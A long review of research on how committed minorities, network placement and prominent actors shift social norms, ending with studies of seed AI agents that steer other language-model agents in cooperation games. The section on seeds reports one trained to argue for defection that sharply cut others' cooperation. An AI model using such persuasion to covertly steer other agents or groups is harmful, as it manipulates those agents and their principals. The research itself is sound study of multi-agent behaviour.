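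The model correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of the 24 groups in the first four versions. But the thresholds the researchers set were all some way from 35 per cent, where the model's prediction changes from success to failure, so the results are weaker evidence of how well it predicts outcomes near that point.

Students who could set the penalty themselves raised it over time, especially after losing money to it, and this made the trap worse. They apparently wanted to avoid the costs of a transition. Instant feedback also did little good, because potential first movers quickly saw that almost everyone else was still choosing blue, and fewer of them tried to switch.

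The poll was the most successful of the measures that left the threshold at 43 per cent. It let each student state a preference in period 14, when most could be expected to prefer green. The poll helped the students switch together, and they had a financial interest in knowing when the others would switch, whereas the average norm message has very little effect. A planner that suspects its group would welcome a change could therefore ask people what they want before or alongside setting an example.

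No group in this experiment contained planted actors. The closest equivalent was the reward for the four students who had chosen the winning colour for longest. It produced a core of early switchers in all six groups, but only three groups changed. Early switchers are therefore useful but not always enough, even when everyone would gain from the change. Most of them, even in groups that changed, would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue. They tended to be more willing to take risks and less inclined to conform. A planner that accepts the lower earnings can switch early in a group that lacks such people.

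### Norms without a tipping point

A norm of contributing to a common pot may have no tipping point. In the linear public goods game, giving never becomes profitable, however many others give, and conditional cooperators only partly match what others give. In a large group where some members always give all 20 tokens and the rest behave like the average player in the Zurich experiments, the earlier formula implies that the rest settle at about 1.7 tokens with no committed givers, 4.5 when a quarter of the group is committed and 6.6 when half is. Contributions rise gradually with the share of committed givers and would fall again if those givers left.

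Tipping is possible if people respond strongly enough to what others do. *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (2021) models populations with different preferences and finds that the same intervention can tip one population, barely affect another and provoke a backlash in a third. Tipping is most likely when the behaviour requires little sacrifice and many people dislike being better off than others who contribute. It is least likely when the behaviour requires a large sacrifice and people are selfish or mainly resent being worse off. A planner should therefore work out whether people gain by matching others before it relies on a critical mass.

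### Where to place a few actors

A planner with three actors in a company of 1,000 people controls 0.3 per cent of the group. If everyone deals with everyone else equally often, three actors will almost certainly fail. But in a team of ten whose members mostly deal with one another, the same three actors make up 30 per cent.

Whether the new behaviour spreads after such a team has switched depends on the team's position in the network. Easley and Kleinberg illustrate this with a network of 17 people. The new option has a payoff of 3 and the old one 2, so people switch when at least two fifths of their contacts have switched. Two initial adopters win over five others, but the spread then stops because the remaining ten people have too many contacts among themselves. In general, if every member of a circle has more than three fifths of their contacts inside it, no member will be the first to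 switch, because fewer than two fifths of their contacts are outside.

A planner could restart the spread in this network by persuading one more person, if it picked the right one. Either of two well-placed people would bring in the whole resisting circle nearby, while two of their neighbours would bring in nobody. Making the new option slightly better, by raising its payoff from 3 to 4, would lower the threshold to a third, and everyone would eventually switch. The example makes change look more secure than it is, because nobody in it ever goes back. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) notes that threshold models usually don't let people return to the old behaviour, although real people often do.

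The most popular people aren't necessarily the best ones to recruit. Guilbeault and Centola (2021), in *Topological measures for identifying and predicting the spread of complex contagions*, used the friendship networks of American school students to simulate behaviours that people adopt only after several of their contacts have. Each simulation began with a person and some of that person's friends rather than with scattered individuals. People with the most friends, and people who linked otherwise separate circles, were often poor starting points. News can cross from one circle to another through a single friendship, but these behaviours need several links between the same two circles. The best starting points were in parts of the network with many of these overlapping links.

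Guilbeault and Centola also examined how a microfinance programme spread through 43 Indian villages. Households that scored highest on their measure were more likely than other prominent households to have neighbours who joined after them. This link remained when the researchers controlled for the households' wealth and social standing, but it may have other causes because households weren't randomly assigned to these positions. The measure also requires a full map of who knows whom, which a planner will rarely have. A simpler version of the advice is to place actors where the same people will meet more than one of them.

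In a public goods game, by contrast, Suri and Watts's results favoured spreading actors out. A second generous neighbour may tempt people to take advantage, whereas a second neighbour using a new convention gives people more reason to adopt it.

Committed actors may also reach more people by moving around. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, simulated committed actors who started evenly spaced in a network. The other agents adopted whichever convention had recently been most common among their neighbours. Actors who stayed in place had to make up 28 to 40 per cent of the population for most of it to use the new convention within 200 steps. When each actor had a one-in-ten chance of moving to a neighbouring position at every step, 12 to 18 per cent was enough.

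According to the paper's discussion, even minimal movement reduces the number of committed actors needed by a factor of ten, but in its published comparison of networks the reduction is by a factor of about two to four and a half. Part of the benefit probably comes from the starting positions. An agent with four neighbours and no allies switches only when at least three of those neighbours are committed actors, and evenly spaced actors are seldom grouped that closely unless they move. The simulations didn't test whether stationary actors would do as well if they started close together. Also, only the committed actors could move, so it isn't clear how much their movement would add in a workplace where everybody already moves around.

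### How long to persist

In the naming game, whether a planner should continue after seeing little response for a while depends on whether its committed minority exceeds the critical mass. Xie and colleagues found that above about 10 per cent, the time until everyone agrees grows only with the logarithm of the group's size, so doubling the group adds a fixed amount to the wait. Below that, the time grows exponentially with the group's size, so doubling the group roughly squares the wait. A minority that is slightly too small could still succeed by chance in a group of 20, but in a group of thousands the wait would be too long to be practical.

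The planner can't easily tell whether its committed minority is large enough. Suppose that people use the most common of the last 12 names they heard, as in Centola and colleagues' model, and choose at random if there is a tie. By a rough calculation for a large group, a committed minority of 24 per cent gets about 7 per cent of the others to use the new name at any one time, and then progress stops. With a minority of 25 per cent, progress nearly stops at the same level but continues until everyone has switched, so the two attempts look the same for a long time. The 6 per cent in the groups where Centola and colleagues' confederates failed is close to the 7 per cent at which an attempt just short of success would stall.

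An attempt that would have succeeded can fail if the planner stops too early. In Centola and colleagues' simulations of a group of 1,000, minorities of 25 to 30 per cent had not always won after 45 rounds, the average length of their experiment, but nearly all had after 100. Setbacks don't prove that an attempt is failing. In Shymanski and colleagues' simulations, agents who had adopted the new convention often went back to the old one when a committed actor moved away, even in runs where everyone eventually switched. Doubling the number of committed actors cut the time to full adoption by roughly two thirds.

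If progress has stalled, adding actors or moving the existing ones into a smaller circle is a better test than waiting. Near the critical mass, one more actor can make the difference between no lasting change and a complete one. Once the change is complete, the actors could in principle stop, because everyone would then expect the new convention. Centola and colleagues' confederates kept using the new name until the end, so the experiment didn't test whether the new convention would have survived without them.

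## What can one widely seen actor do that an ordinary one cannot?

Centola and colleagues needed many confederates partly because each one met only one player at a time. A prominent agent is one whose behaviour everyone sees, including people who come later. Each observer also knows that the others have seen it. Under some conditions, this lets a single act change a norm that would otherwise take a large committed minority to overturn.

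### A chain of generations

Acemoglu and Jackson (2015), in *History, Expectations, and Leadership in the Evolution of Social Norms*, work out these conditions for a simplified society in which one person is born in each period and lives for two periods. Each person deals with their predecessor when young and their successor when old. Everyone decides at the start whether to cooperate and keeps to that decision for life. Two people who both cooperate gain β each. Someone who cooperates alone loses α, and someone who refuses neither gains nor loses, whatever the other person does.

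This is a coordination game, and "cooperating" need not be good for anyone outside the game. One of the economists' examples is a police force that pairs each young officer with an older one. Officers make more from bribes if their partners take them too. An officer who was corrupt when young can still be punished for it later, and so has little to gain from becoming honest mid-career.

Let p be the probability that the predecessor cooperated, s the probability that the successor will cooperate if this person does, and λ the weight that people give to their dealings with the successor. Cooperating is worthwhile if

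(1 − λ)p + λs ≥ α / (α + β)

The right-hand side measures how risky it is to cooperate. People have to estimate p because they get only an unreliable private signal of what their predecessor did. A few people always cooperate and a few always refuse, so even where nearly everyone refuses, a signal of cooperation might be accurate. Occasionally someone is prominent, and all later generations know exactly what that person chose.

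### An act that pays only because people see it

Suppose that each person gains 4 from mutual cooperation and loses 6 by cooperating alone, and that people care equally about their predecessor and successor. Five per cent of people always cooperate and 5 per cent always refuse. For simplicity, the private sign is either favourable or unfavourable, and is right 90 per cent of the time. Prominent people are very rare. The last one refused, and everyone with a choice has refused since.

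Of every 1,000 people, 50 have a predecessor who cooperated, and 45 of those 50 get a favourable sign. The other 950 have a predecessor who refused, and 95 of them get a favourable sign by mistake. So if someone gets a favourable sign, the chance that their predecessor cooperated is 45 in 140, or about 32 per cent.

An ordinary person must expect their successor to dismiss a favourable sign in the same way and to cooperate only 5 per cent of the time. When a prominent person cooperates, their successor will know it for certain and will cooperate in return, unless they are one of the 5 per cent who always refuse.

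| Who cooperates | Expected gain from predecessor | Expected gain from successor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary person | −2.8 | −5.5 | −4.1 |
| Prominent person | −2.8 | +3.5 | +0.4 |

Refusing earns 0, so the ordinary person refuses and the prominent person cooperates. They have the same payoffs and the same evidence about the past, and differ only in how the successor will respond.

The new norm then sustains itself because people interpret the signs differently. Someone who gets an unfavourable sign now believes there is a 68 per cent chance that the predecessor cooperated, and so cooperates too.

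Even the prominent person needed a favourable sign before cooperating. Under the old norm, people get an unfavourable sign 86 per cent of the time. A prominent person who cooperated after an unfavourable sign would lose 1.2 on average, so a self-interested person would refuse. A planner that accepts this loss can cooperate without waiting for a favourable sign.

### Why everyone has to see it

The successor follows a prominent person's example because later generations know about it too. Suppose that only the successor sees the prominent person cooperate, and everyone later believes that nothing has changed. The successor would gain 4 by cooperating in return, but would then expect to lose 5.5 in dealing with the next person. The average is −0.75, so the successor refuses. If everyone has seen the act, the successor expects to gain 3.5 from the next person instead, and so cooperates.

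Acemoglu and Jackson prove more generally that people are at least as willing to cooperate when all later generations will see what they did as when only the next one will. This wider visibility can help even if the next generation gets only an unreliable sign of the act. If that generation knows that future ones will learn what happened and take it as a guide, cooperating becomes safer.

Leaders in small laboratory groups had less influence as the group grew. In the model, however, a larger generation can make a prominent act more influential, because each person's private sign concerns only one of many predecessors, so people rely more on the last prominent act. This result assumes that the prominent person's whole generation acts the same way, which visibility alone does not ensure.

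The economists' historical examples include Nelson Mandela and George Washington. Mandela wore the South African rugby team's jersey to present the team with the 1995 World Cup trophy, although the team had long been a symbol of apartheid. Washington refused to be considered for a third term as president. Neither act involved giving an order. The examples illustrate the model but don't test it, since both men also held office and much else was changing at the time.

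An actor that isn't already prominent may be able to become prominent by making a remarkable sacrifice. But Acemoglu and Jackson point out that if people expect someone else to make the sacrifice soon, they have less reason to make it themselves.

### When history decides

How far a prominent person can change the norm depends on how much people care about the future. With the other numbers in the example unchanged, the weight on the successor, λ, has these effects after a prominent refusal:

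| Weight on the successor | What people with a choice do |
|---|---|
| Below 0.44 | All refuse, including prominent people |
| 0.44 to 0.52 | Only a prominent person with a favourable sign cooperates, which ends the low norm |
| 0.52 to 0.63 | Cooperation begins to recover without a prominent person |
| Above 0.63 | All cooperate straight away |

People who care mostly about their predecessor gain little from a successor's good response, so no self-interested leader comes forward. History determines the norm in such a society, because people keep doing whatever the last prominent person did. The last two rows are optimistic because they describe the most cooperative behaviour compatible with self-interest. A society in which people expected less of one another could do worse.

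A planner that accepts a loss could change the norm even in the first row. If people cared only about their predecessors, the successor of a prominent cooperator would still cooperate, because that predecessor certainly cooperated. But the planner would lose almost 6 after an unfavourable sign, compared with 1.2 when people care equally about their predecessors and successors.

Leading is also easier in the model than in the public goods game, because people gain by returning cooperation. Acemoglu and Jackson consider a version in which people do best by refusing to cooperate while the other person cooperates. People then cooperate only to avoid losing their successor's cooperation, which requires that they care enough about the successor's behavior and that the private signs are accurate enough.

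### How cooperation drifts back

In the original example, cooperation lasts until a prominent person refuses. Cooperation is less secure when cooperating alone brings a larger loss. Suppose the loss is 20 instead of 6, and a planner cooperates prominently anyway. The next person knows this and cooperates unless committed to refusing, so the probability of cooperation is 95 per cent.

The person after that has only a private sign to judge by, and an unfavourable one is now enough to make them refuse, so the probability of cooperation falls to 82 per cent. The following person has to allow for the possibility that their predecessor refused, either because they were committed to refusing or because they saw an unfavourable sign. Over the next three generations the probability falls to 73, 67 and 62 per cent, and it eventually settles at 50.

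Acemoglu and Jackson call this pattern reversion. It also works in the other direction. In the third row of the table, cooperation recovers after a prominent refusal as the memory of it becomes less relevant. Another prominent act of cooperation would bring cooperation back to 95 per cent, so a planner facing reversion needs to repeat its example from time to time. If the loss from cooperating alone were 40, the planner's example would not shift the norm even temporarily. People would foresee that someone a few generations later would refuse even after a favourable sign, which would make refusing the better choice for the person before, and so on back to the planner's immediate successor.

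A prominent person can do as much harm by defecting as good by cooperating. In the original example, the defector's successor would lose 6 by cooperating and could gain at most 3.5 from the next person, so the successor refuses to cooperate and the low norm returns. Acemoglu and Jackson explain in a VoxEU article that a prominent person's corruption also spreads to people it never directly affected, because they deal with others whom it did affect and know that later generations will judge their conduct in light of that corruption.

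By a rough calculation, a prominent person in this example has an 18 per cent chance of ending a low norm and a 5 per cent chance of ending a high one. The second figure is lower because only people committed to refusing would give up a profitable norm. In the trust experiments described earlier, selfish behaviour affected people more than cooperative behaviour did. The model leaves out this difference, so high norms may be more fragile in real groups.

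### Influential pupils

In 56 New Jersey middle schools with 24,191 pupils, Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow tested whether conspicuous people change what others consider normal (*Changing climates of conflict*, 2016). They asked pupils to name up to ten schoolmates they chose to spend time with. The 10% named most often counted as "social referents", whose behaviour others were likely to notice. Teachers would not have picked all of them as leaders. Some were at the centre of their school's conflicts, according to Princeton University's announcement, *Students with influence over peers reduce school bullying by 30 percent* (2016).

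The researchers randomly assigned half of the schools to a programme called Roots. In each, they invited a random group of 20 to 32 pupils, about 5 to 7 per cent of an average school, to take a public stand against conflict. The pupils put up signed posters, gave orange wristbands to schoolmates they saw helping someone or calming a conflict, and held a one-day festival.

The original paper reported that schools with the programme had 30 per cent fewer disciplinary reports of conflict than the other schools. Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow's *Correction* (2018) lowered this to 25 per cent and noted that the overall effect was not statistically significant. The programme may therefore have had no effect on average.

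The evidence that prominence matters is that the programme had a stronger effect in schools where the group, chosen at random, happened to include more referents. AcaWiki's *Changing climates of conflict*, an online summary, gives a reduction of 60 per cent where referents made up a fifth of the group, or about four to six pupils. It also repeats the uncorrected 30 per cent, so the 60 may be too high as well. Referents also led other pupils to see conflict as less normal, which is consistent with the model. But the wristbands were small rewards, and the pupils had training in handling conflict, so the results don't isolate the effect of example.

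*The development and pilot testing of an adolescent bullying intervention in Indonesia* (Bowes, Aryani and colleagues, 2019) reports two pilots of an adapted version of Roots that added training for teachers. Bullying fell in the South Sulawesi pilot, but this covered only four schools, which the researchers had not assigned at random. In a randomised pilot with eight schools in Central Java, bullying rose in schools with and without the programme. Both pilots were too small to show whether the programme works in Indonesia.

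Any change may also fade after the campaign ends. *Effects of Friendship Influence and Normative Pressure on Adolescent Attitudes and Behaviors* warns that pupils who adopt a new norm may return to their old behaviour under their friends' influence. This mechanism differs from the one in Acemoglu and Jackson's model, but a planner would have the same reason to repeat its example.

### Advocates who do it themselves

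A prominent actor can recommend a behaviour without practising it. *Credibility-Enhancing Displays Promote the Provision of Non-Normative Public Goods* (Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues, 2018) studied whether a recommendation alone is enough. It compared 56 Connecticut towns, with 1.4 million residents in total, that ran a campaign for home solar panels between 2012 and 2015. Each town had a volunteer "ambassador", usually someone well connected such as an elected official. Only about 18 of the 56 ambassadors installed panels through the campaign themselves.

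Those 18 recruited 38 per cent more residents than the others, or about 19 more households per town, with a plausible range from 4 to 34. Keen ambassadors might have been more likely both to buy panels and to persuade their neighbours, so the researchers used roof suitability to predict who would install. Some ambassadors' roofs were too shaded or badly shaped for panels, which has little to do with enthusiasm. With this method, they estimated an effect of 27 households.

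This method doesn't separate the effect of the ambassador's example from the effect of what the ambassador learned by installing panels, such as how to answer practical questions about the process. The researchers' online experiments avoid this problem because participants only read about an ambassador. Among 200 participants, those who read that the ambassador had installed panels rated their own likelihood of installing them at 5.1 out of 7, compared with 4.0 for those who read that the ambassador had chosen not to.

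Kraft-Todd and colleagues explain the difference by what actions reveal about beliefs. Someone who says a wild mushroom is edible may be mistaken or lying, but someone who eats it evidently believes it. Hermalin argues similarly about leaders who work long hours. A second experiment, with 399 participants, tested the explanation by also telling participants what the ambassador had said in private. They were far more willing to install panels if the ambassador secretly believed in them but had none (4.9) than if the ambassador had them but secretly thought they weren't worthwhile (2.5). Once people knew what the ambassador believed, whether the ambassador had panels made little difference.

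This result is useful to a planner that wants to encourage something rare. Only 0.3 per cent of American households had solar panels, so a truthful message about what others did would have discouraged people. A further experiment found a smaller effect for four even less common behaviours, such as replacing grass lawns and buying only second-hand goods. But participants reported intentions rather than purchases, and every ambassador also made an appeal. Ambassadors without panels had openly declined to follow their own advice, so part of the difference may have arisen because their bad example put people off.

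A planner that doesn't yet have the resources to act may still have some influence by declaring its support. Kessler (2017), in *Announcements of Support and Public Good Provision*, found that giving people an easy way to announce their support for a charity, with no obligation to donate, increased donations by $865 per workplace campaign, or 16 per cent.

### What people infer from a court ruling

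The United States Supreme Court is about as prominent as an actor can be. It can also change the law, so its influence on behaviour is weak evidence of what a planner without that power could do. Its influence on what people believe about one another is better evidence, particularly before a ruling takes effect.

In *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, Tankard and Paluck (2017) studied perceived norms and personal attitudes before and after the Court ruled in favour of same-sex marriage in June 2015. Before the ruling, they gave people an article predicting either a favourable or an unfavourable decision. More than 1,600 people took part, according to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*. Those who read that a favourable ruling was likely thought that more Americans supported same-sex marriage, and became more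 supportive themselves.

The researchers then surveyed 1,063 people five times around the real decision. Immediately afterwards, people thought public support was higher, but their own opinions had not changed. Liberals and conservatives responded alike, according to Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?*. A visible act can therefore change a perceived norm without persuading anyone of its merits. In Acemoglu and Jackson's model, a leader only needs to change expectations.

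A widely seen act can move expectations in the opposite direction. In 2022 the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, against majority opinion. *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights*, by Clark, Paluck and colleagues, found that people's estimates of the share of Americans who supported legal abortion rose by about 2 percentage points after the ruling. Personal opinions hardly changed. The Court's perceived legitimacy fell by 11 points among Democrats and rose by 7 to 8 among Republicans.

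Clark and colleagues attribute the change in perceived support to heavy coverage of opposition to the ruling, including polls showing that most Americans disagreed with it. Shared expectations make a prominent act powerful, but they can also work against the actor when everyone sees that the act is unpopular.

The evidence for this reversal is not strong. The surveys had no comparison group that was unaware of the ruling. In an experiment reported in *Can Dobbs Change Minds on Abortion?*, Fornaro showed some of 1,536 American adults an excerpt about the decision, then asked all of them about public opinion and their own views. The excerpt had no significant effect on either. But it could not reproduce weeks of news coverage and public reaction, so the experiment doesn't rule out Clark and colleagues' explanation.

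It may also matter whether the prominent actor belongs to the community. Anti-gay bias declined more sharply in states that had legalised same-sex marriage themselves, according to McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S.* Inverse reported that in the 15 states that had not, bias had been falling but rose after the Supreme Court's decision. Eric Hehman, a psychologist on the research team, suspects that people there felt the federal decision threatened their values. This evidence is only suggestive because the states differed in many other ways. Still, a planner from outside a community may do better by finding a prominent member who is willing to go first.

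## Do AI agents follow the example of other AI agents?

Companies increasingly deploy AI agents, programs that use a language model to decide what to do, alongside agents that other companies control. A planner in such a group can't retrain the other companies' agents, but it can add a seed agent, which it has trained or instructed to behave in a chosen way. The simulated planner described earlier could only contribute to a common pot, and it influenced simple learning programs through their earnings. Agents built on language models can also read and argue, so a seed agent has more ways to influence them.

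### One trained agent in a team of five

In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested seed agents in the Red-Black Game, in which two teams of five agents play ten rounds. Each round, each team chooses Black (cooperate) or Red (defect), and its points depend on both teams' choices.

| | Other team chooses Black | Other team chooses Red |
|---|---|---|
| Own team chooses Black | 3 | −6 |
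| Own team chooses Red | 6 | −3 |

Whatever the other team does, a team that chooses Black instead of Red scores 3 points fewer and the other team scores 9 more. The dilemma therefore resembles a public goods game played between teams. Points are multiplied by three in round 5, by five in round 8 and by ten in round 10, so defecting is especially tempting in those rounds.

Before each choice, the five teammates take turns recommending a colour and explaining why, so later speakers can answer earlier ones. Then they vote, and the majority decides. The researchers presented the game through various stories, such as countries deciding whether to share vaccines.

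Hsing and colleagues created the seed by training Qwen3-14B, a small model, to produce answers like those of a larger model, Kimi-K2. In a preliminary comparison, Kimi-K2 had cooperated well and Qwen3-14B had scored worst. Kimi-K2 wrote the example answers for situations from 10,000 simulated games. The seed learned to argue for cooperation as well as choose it, because the answers had to respond to teammates' points, appeal to everyone's welfare and recommend cooperation even after the other team had taken advantage of it.

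Teams of five unmodified Qwen3-14B agents cooperated in 24.8 per cent of rounds in stories that the training had not covered. Replacing one of the five with a seed raised cooperation to 62.2 per cent. A single seed also raised cooperation among agents built on another company's model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, from 65 to 92 per cent. Its effect on a third model, Mistral-Small, was smaller and less consistent.

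The content of the training mattered. Five agents trained on general reasoning cooperated in 31 per cent of rounds, compared with 95.6 per cent for five seeds. When told to cooperate, Kimi-K2 was a less effective seed than the small model it had taught. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, was more effective than the trained seed when the researchers told it to cooperate and less effective when they didn't.

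### Does the seed lead by acting or by arguing?

Hsing and colleagues repeated the game with muted seeds to separate the effect of the seed's example from that of its arguments. A muted seed still voted, but during the discussion it could only announce its vote.

| Seeds in a team of five | Cooperation, seeds argue | Cooperation, seeds muted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 38% |
| 2 | 82% | 44% |
| 3 | 89% | 50% |
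| 4 | 98% | 50% |

One seed that argues adds about 37 percentage points compared with a team that has no seed, while one that only states its vote adds about 13. On these figures, roughly two thirds of the arguing seed's effect comes from its arguments. Hsing and colleagues conclude that persuasion drives the change, not the seed's presence or its visible choice.

Even the remaining 13 points may not mean that any teammate followed the seed's example, because the seed itself casts one of the five votes. If agents vote independently and a team of five unmodified agents cooperates a quarter of the time, having one member always vote Black would raise cooperation to about 45 per cent, even if nobody else changed. Real votes are probably correlated, since the agents are copies of one another, which would make the effect smaller. Still, the seed's own vote could easily produce a rise to 38 per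 cent. One agent trained only in general reasoning raised cooperation to 41 per cent, so a difference of this size may not need much explanation.

A silent example also has little chance of working in this game. A silent planner can influence others mainly by acting consistently, but the researchers cleared each round's discussion from the agents' memory before the next round and left only the result. A teammate therefore couldn't notice that the seed had voted Black every time.

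The reported cooperation rate with three or four muted seeds is 50 per cent, which is puzzling because three seeds that vote Black are a majority of five, so their team should cooperate in every round. Muted seeds may often have voted Red, which would mean that muting changed their votes as well as silencing them. Or the 50 per cent may be an average over both teams, with the seeded team always choosing Black and the team without seeds always choosing Red. The two teams' combined points fit this second explanation, and according to the paper's appendix, the opposing team always chose Red in the main experiments.

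If that explanation is right, a team with one muted seed cooperated in about 76 per cent of rounds, and the comparison with seeds that argue could even reverse. The published figures aren't enough to tell whether it is right. The muted test is the most direct comparison of acting with arguing among AI agents, but it is weaker evidence against silent example than the gap between 38 and 62 per cent suggests.

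Results from larger teams are better evidence that a seed's words matter. In two of the stories, teams of ten cooperated in 40 and 42 per cent of rounds without a seed, and in 98 and 100 per cent with one. The seed's single vote can't account for that increase, so most teammates must have changed their votes. In teams of five, one seed raised cooperation from 38 to 80 per cent in one of these stories but only from 32 to 36 per cent in the other. Human leaders in the public goods game lost influence as their groups grew, but a seed that addresses the whole team reaches every extra member with the same message, and those it convinces may repeat its arguments.

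Hsing and colleagues also ran a public goods game with no vote, where they could measure what the unmodified agents gave. Those agents' average contribution rose from 58.5 with no seeds to 65.8 with one and 73.4 with four, apparently as percentages of the most an agent could give. The seeds influenced the other agents, but much less than in the team game.

Someone who can add a seed to a group and let it talk can spread defection about as easily as cooperation. Hsing and colleagues trained another seed on arguments for defecting and put it among unmodified LLaMA agents, whose cooperation fell from 62 to 13 per cent, about four fifths of the largest possible fall. In the abstract version of the game, a cooperative seed had raised LLaMA agents' cooperation from 62 to 90 per cent, about three quarters of the largest possible rise.

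### Agents that set an example without speaking

*Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing action alone. Ten agents played ten rounds of a public goods game and could not talk. In each round, every agent chose what share of its current wealth to contribute, and each member received 0.3 tokens for every token in the pot. The agents ran on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. In some groups, one or two of the ten were simple bots that always gave everything.

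Agents initially contributed about 55 per cent of their wealth. In the researchers' statistical model, this share fell by 3.1 percentage points a round without a bot and by 0.2 points with one bot. With two bots, it rose by 1.2 points a round. These figures exclude the bots' own contributions, so the other agents did give more. This shows that language-model agents can follow an example that nobody explains to them, provided they see its results round after round.

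Letting agents see each member's contribution, instead of only the average, slowed the decline about as much as adding one bot did. But visibility doesn't always help. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) let ten copies of the small model Qwen2.5-7B observe one another's past actions in six different games, again without messages. In five of the games, agents copied those they observed. In the sixth, where the group did best by spreading out, they avoided doing what the others did. In the public goods game, agents copied free riding, and the group did best when its members couldn't observe one another.

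No bot gave generously in Ilami and Heydari's groups, so agents that looked at their neighbours mostly saw reasons to hold back. The two experiments used different models and somewhat different games, which may also explain why visibility had opposite effects. A planner that wants agents to see its good example should still consider what else they will see.

Hu and colleagues asked each agent to predict the others' average contribution. In groups with two bots, agents underestimated this average by about 5 points more than in groups without bots, and gave about 4 points less relative to their own predictions. The researchers interpret this as scepticism combined with free riding. A simpler explanation may be that the agents were matching the group imperfectly, as people do, rather than exploiting the bots. Two bots that give everything raise the average of an agent's nine groupmates by about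 10 points, so an agent that only half adjusted its prediction would end up 5 points too low. Most of the conditional cooperators in Zurich also gave less than they expected from others.

### What remains when the seeds leave

Hsing and colleagues removed the seeds from teams that had settled into cooperating and replaced them with unmodified agents.

| Seeds removed | Cooperation before | Cooperation after |
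|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.6% | 64.3% |
| 2 | 98.1% | 69.0% |
| 3 | 100% | 82.5% |

After the researchers removed the seeds, cooperation fell in every case but stayed far above the 24.8 per cent rate in teams that had never had a seed. That comparison is too favourable to the seeds, because the researchers removed them only once cooperation was high and stable, and teams that reach that point may be more cooperative than average anyway. Before the removal, teams with one seed had been cooperating in 92.6 per cent of rounds, compared with the usual 62.2 per cent.

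How well cooperation lasted also depended on the story. It persisted almost completely in the stories about a pandemic and about AI safety research, and fell most in the abstract game and a story about an election. Hsing and colleagues suggest that a story with an obvious moral purpose lets the remaining agents reconstruct the seed's arguments. But some of these stories may have encouraged cooperation from the start. In the preliminary comparison, in which the researchers told agents to value everyone's welfare, two teams of unmodified Qwen3-14B agents earned 138 of a possible 150 points in the pandemic story.

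The remaining agents could still see the result of the previous round, which the seeds had helped produce. They might therefore have kept cooperating because it had recently worked, not because they had changed in a lasting way. Hsing and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing the same agents in a new game.

Hu and colleagues ran a test of that kind with their silent bots. After ten rounds, each agent played once with what it was told were nine strangers, keeping only its own summary of the beliefs it had formed. Earlier play with generous bots made no significant difference to how much the agents gave. In Harrell's experiment with people, followers of generous leaders continued to give more in an anonymous round, but they were still in the same groups. The evidence on AI agents suggests that a norm can last for a while in the group where it formed, but gives little reason to expect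 agents to carry it into other groups.

The seed also has to resist the group's influence. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) ran a public goods game with 12 agents in groups of four, with the pot multiplied by 1.6, as in Zurich. Partway through, they replaced four of the 12 with agents instructed to expect contributions half as high as the prevailing level. Within five rounds, the newcomers' contributions had moved back towards everyone else's, almost completely if the group had played 20 rounds before the replacement and less completely if it had played ten. A planner whose instructions leave its agents free to adapt may therefore find that they join the majority instead of remaining a committed minority.

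Muralidharan and colleagues also compared discussion with letting agents choose their partners, as ways for a group to correct members who gave less than the others. Discussion raised those members' next contributions by nearly six times as much. But once the agents were stating what they expected from one another, discussion didn't raise average contributions, and in one model it lowered them. Discussion brought agents' contributions closer together without necessarily making them larger, which may be why it matters so much which agents speak.

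### When agents meet in pairs

A seed in the Red-Black Game speaks to its whole team at once. Hsing and colleagues used Sugarscape to test seeds that can speak to only one agent at a time. In this simulated world, 100 agents move around a grid collecting sugar and spice. Each agent needs both to survive but uses up one much faster than the other, so it has to trade with agents that have the opposite need. When two agents meet, they talk, propose a trade and then choose whether to honour it.

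The researchers mixed trained agents, also instructed to be altruistic, with unmodified agents that had neutral instructions. Trades between the two kinds succeeded about 80 per cent of the time. But for a long time the unmodified agents didn't start treating one another better, which is the change a planner needs.

| Share of trained agents | Success of trades between unmodified agents, whole run | Success in steps 61 to 80 |
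|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34.8% | 17.9% |
| 20% | 34.5% | 9.7% |
| 40% | 30.2% | 30.0% |
| 50% | 38.2% | 55.3% |

Trade among the unmodified agents clearly improved only when trained agents made up half the population, and then mostly late in the run. Hsing and colleagues explain this by the agents' early experiences. After each encounter, an agent updates its view of how much others can be trusted. Failed trades make it more selfish, which leads to more failed trades. When trained agents made up less than half the population, unmodified agents had too many bad encounters for the good ones to outweigh.

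The exact threshold is uncertain because the researchers tried only three shares above zero. Many agents had also starved by the later steps, so the survivors may have been the better traders. Still, the result differs greatly from that of one seed in a team of ten. The difference resembles that between a prominent actor, whom everyone can see, and Centola's confederates, who met one person at a time.

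Hsing and colleagues also compared two Sugarscape populations, one made up entirely of trained agents and the other entirely of untrained agents, after telling both to exploit others. The trained agents completed 91.5 per cent of their trades, compared with 21.6 per cent for the untrained ones. This shows that the training carried over to a new setting. It doesn't show whether seeds influence other agents, because no agent in either population could have learned from the other kind.

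### Conventions in populations of language models

Committed actors should have an easier task in a coordination game. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, gave 24 copies of a language model a version of the naming game. Paired agents each picked a letter, gaining 100 points if the letters matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five encounters but wasn't told that it belonged to a population. With all four models tested, the whole population settled on one letter.

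The letter a group settled on was often not random, even when individual agents had no initial preference. An agent running on Llama-3.1-70B with no history picked Q and M about equally often. A preference appeared after a few failures. An agent that had failed to match with M and then with Q went back to M 85 per cent of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. This asymmetry, repeated across many encounters, made M the stronger convention, which a test of a single new agent would not have revealed.

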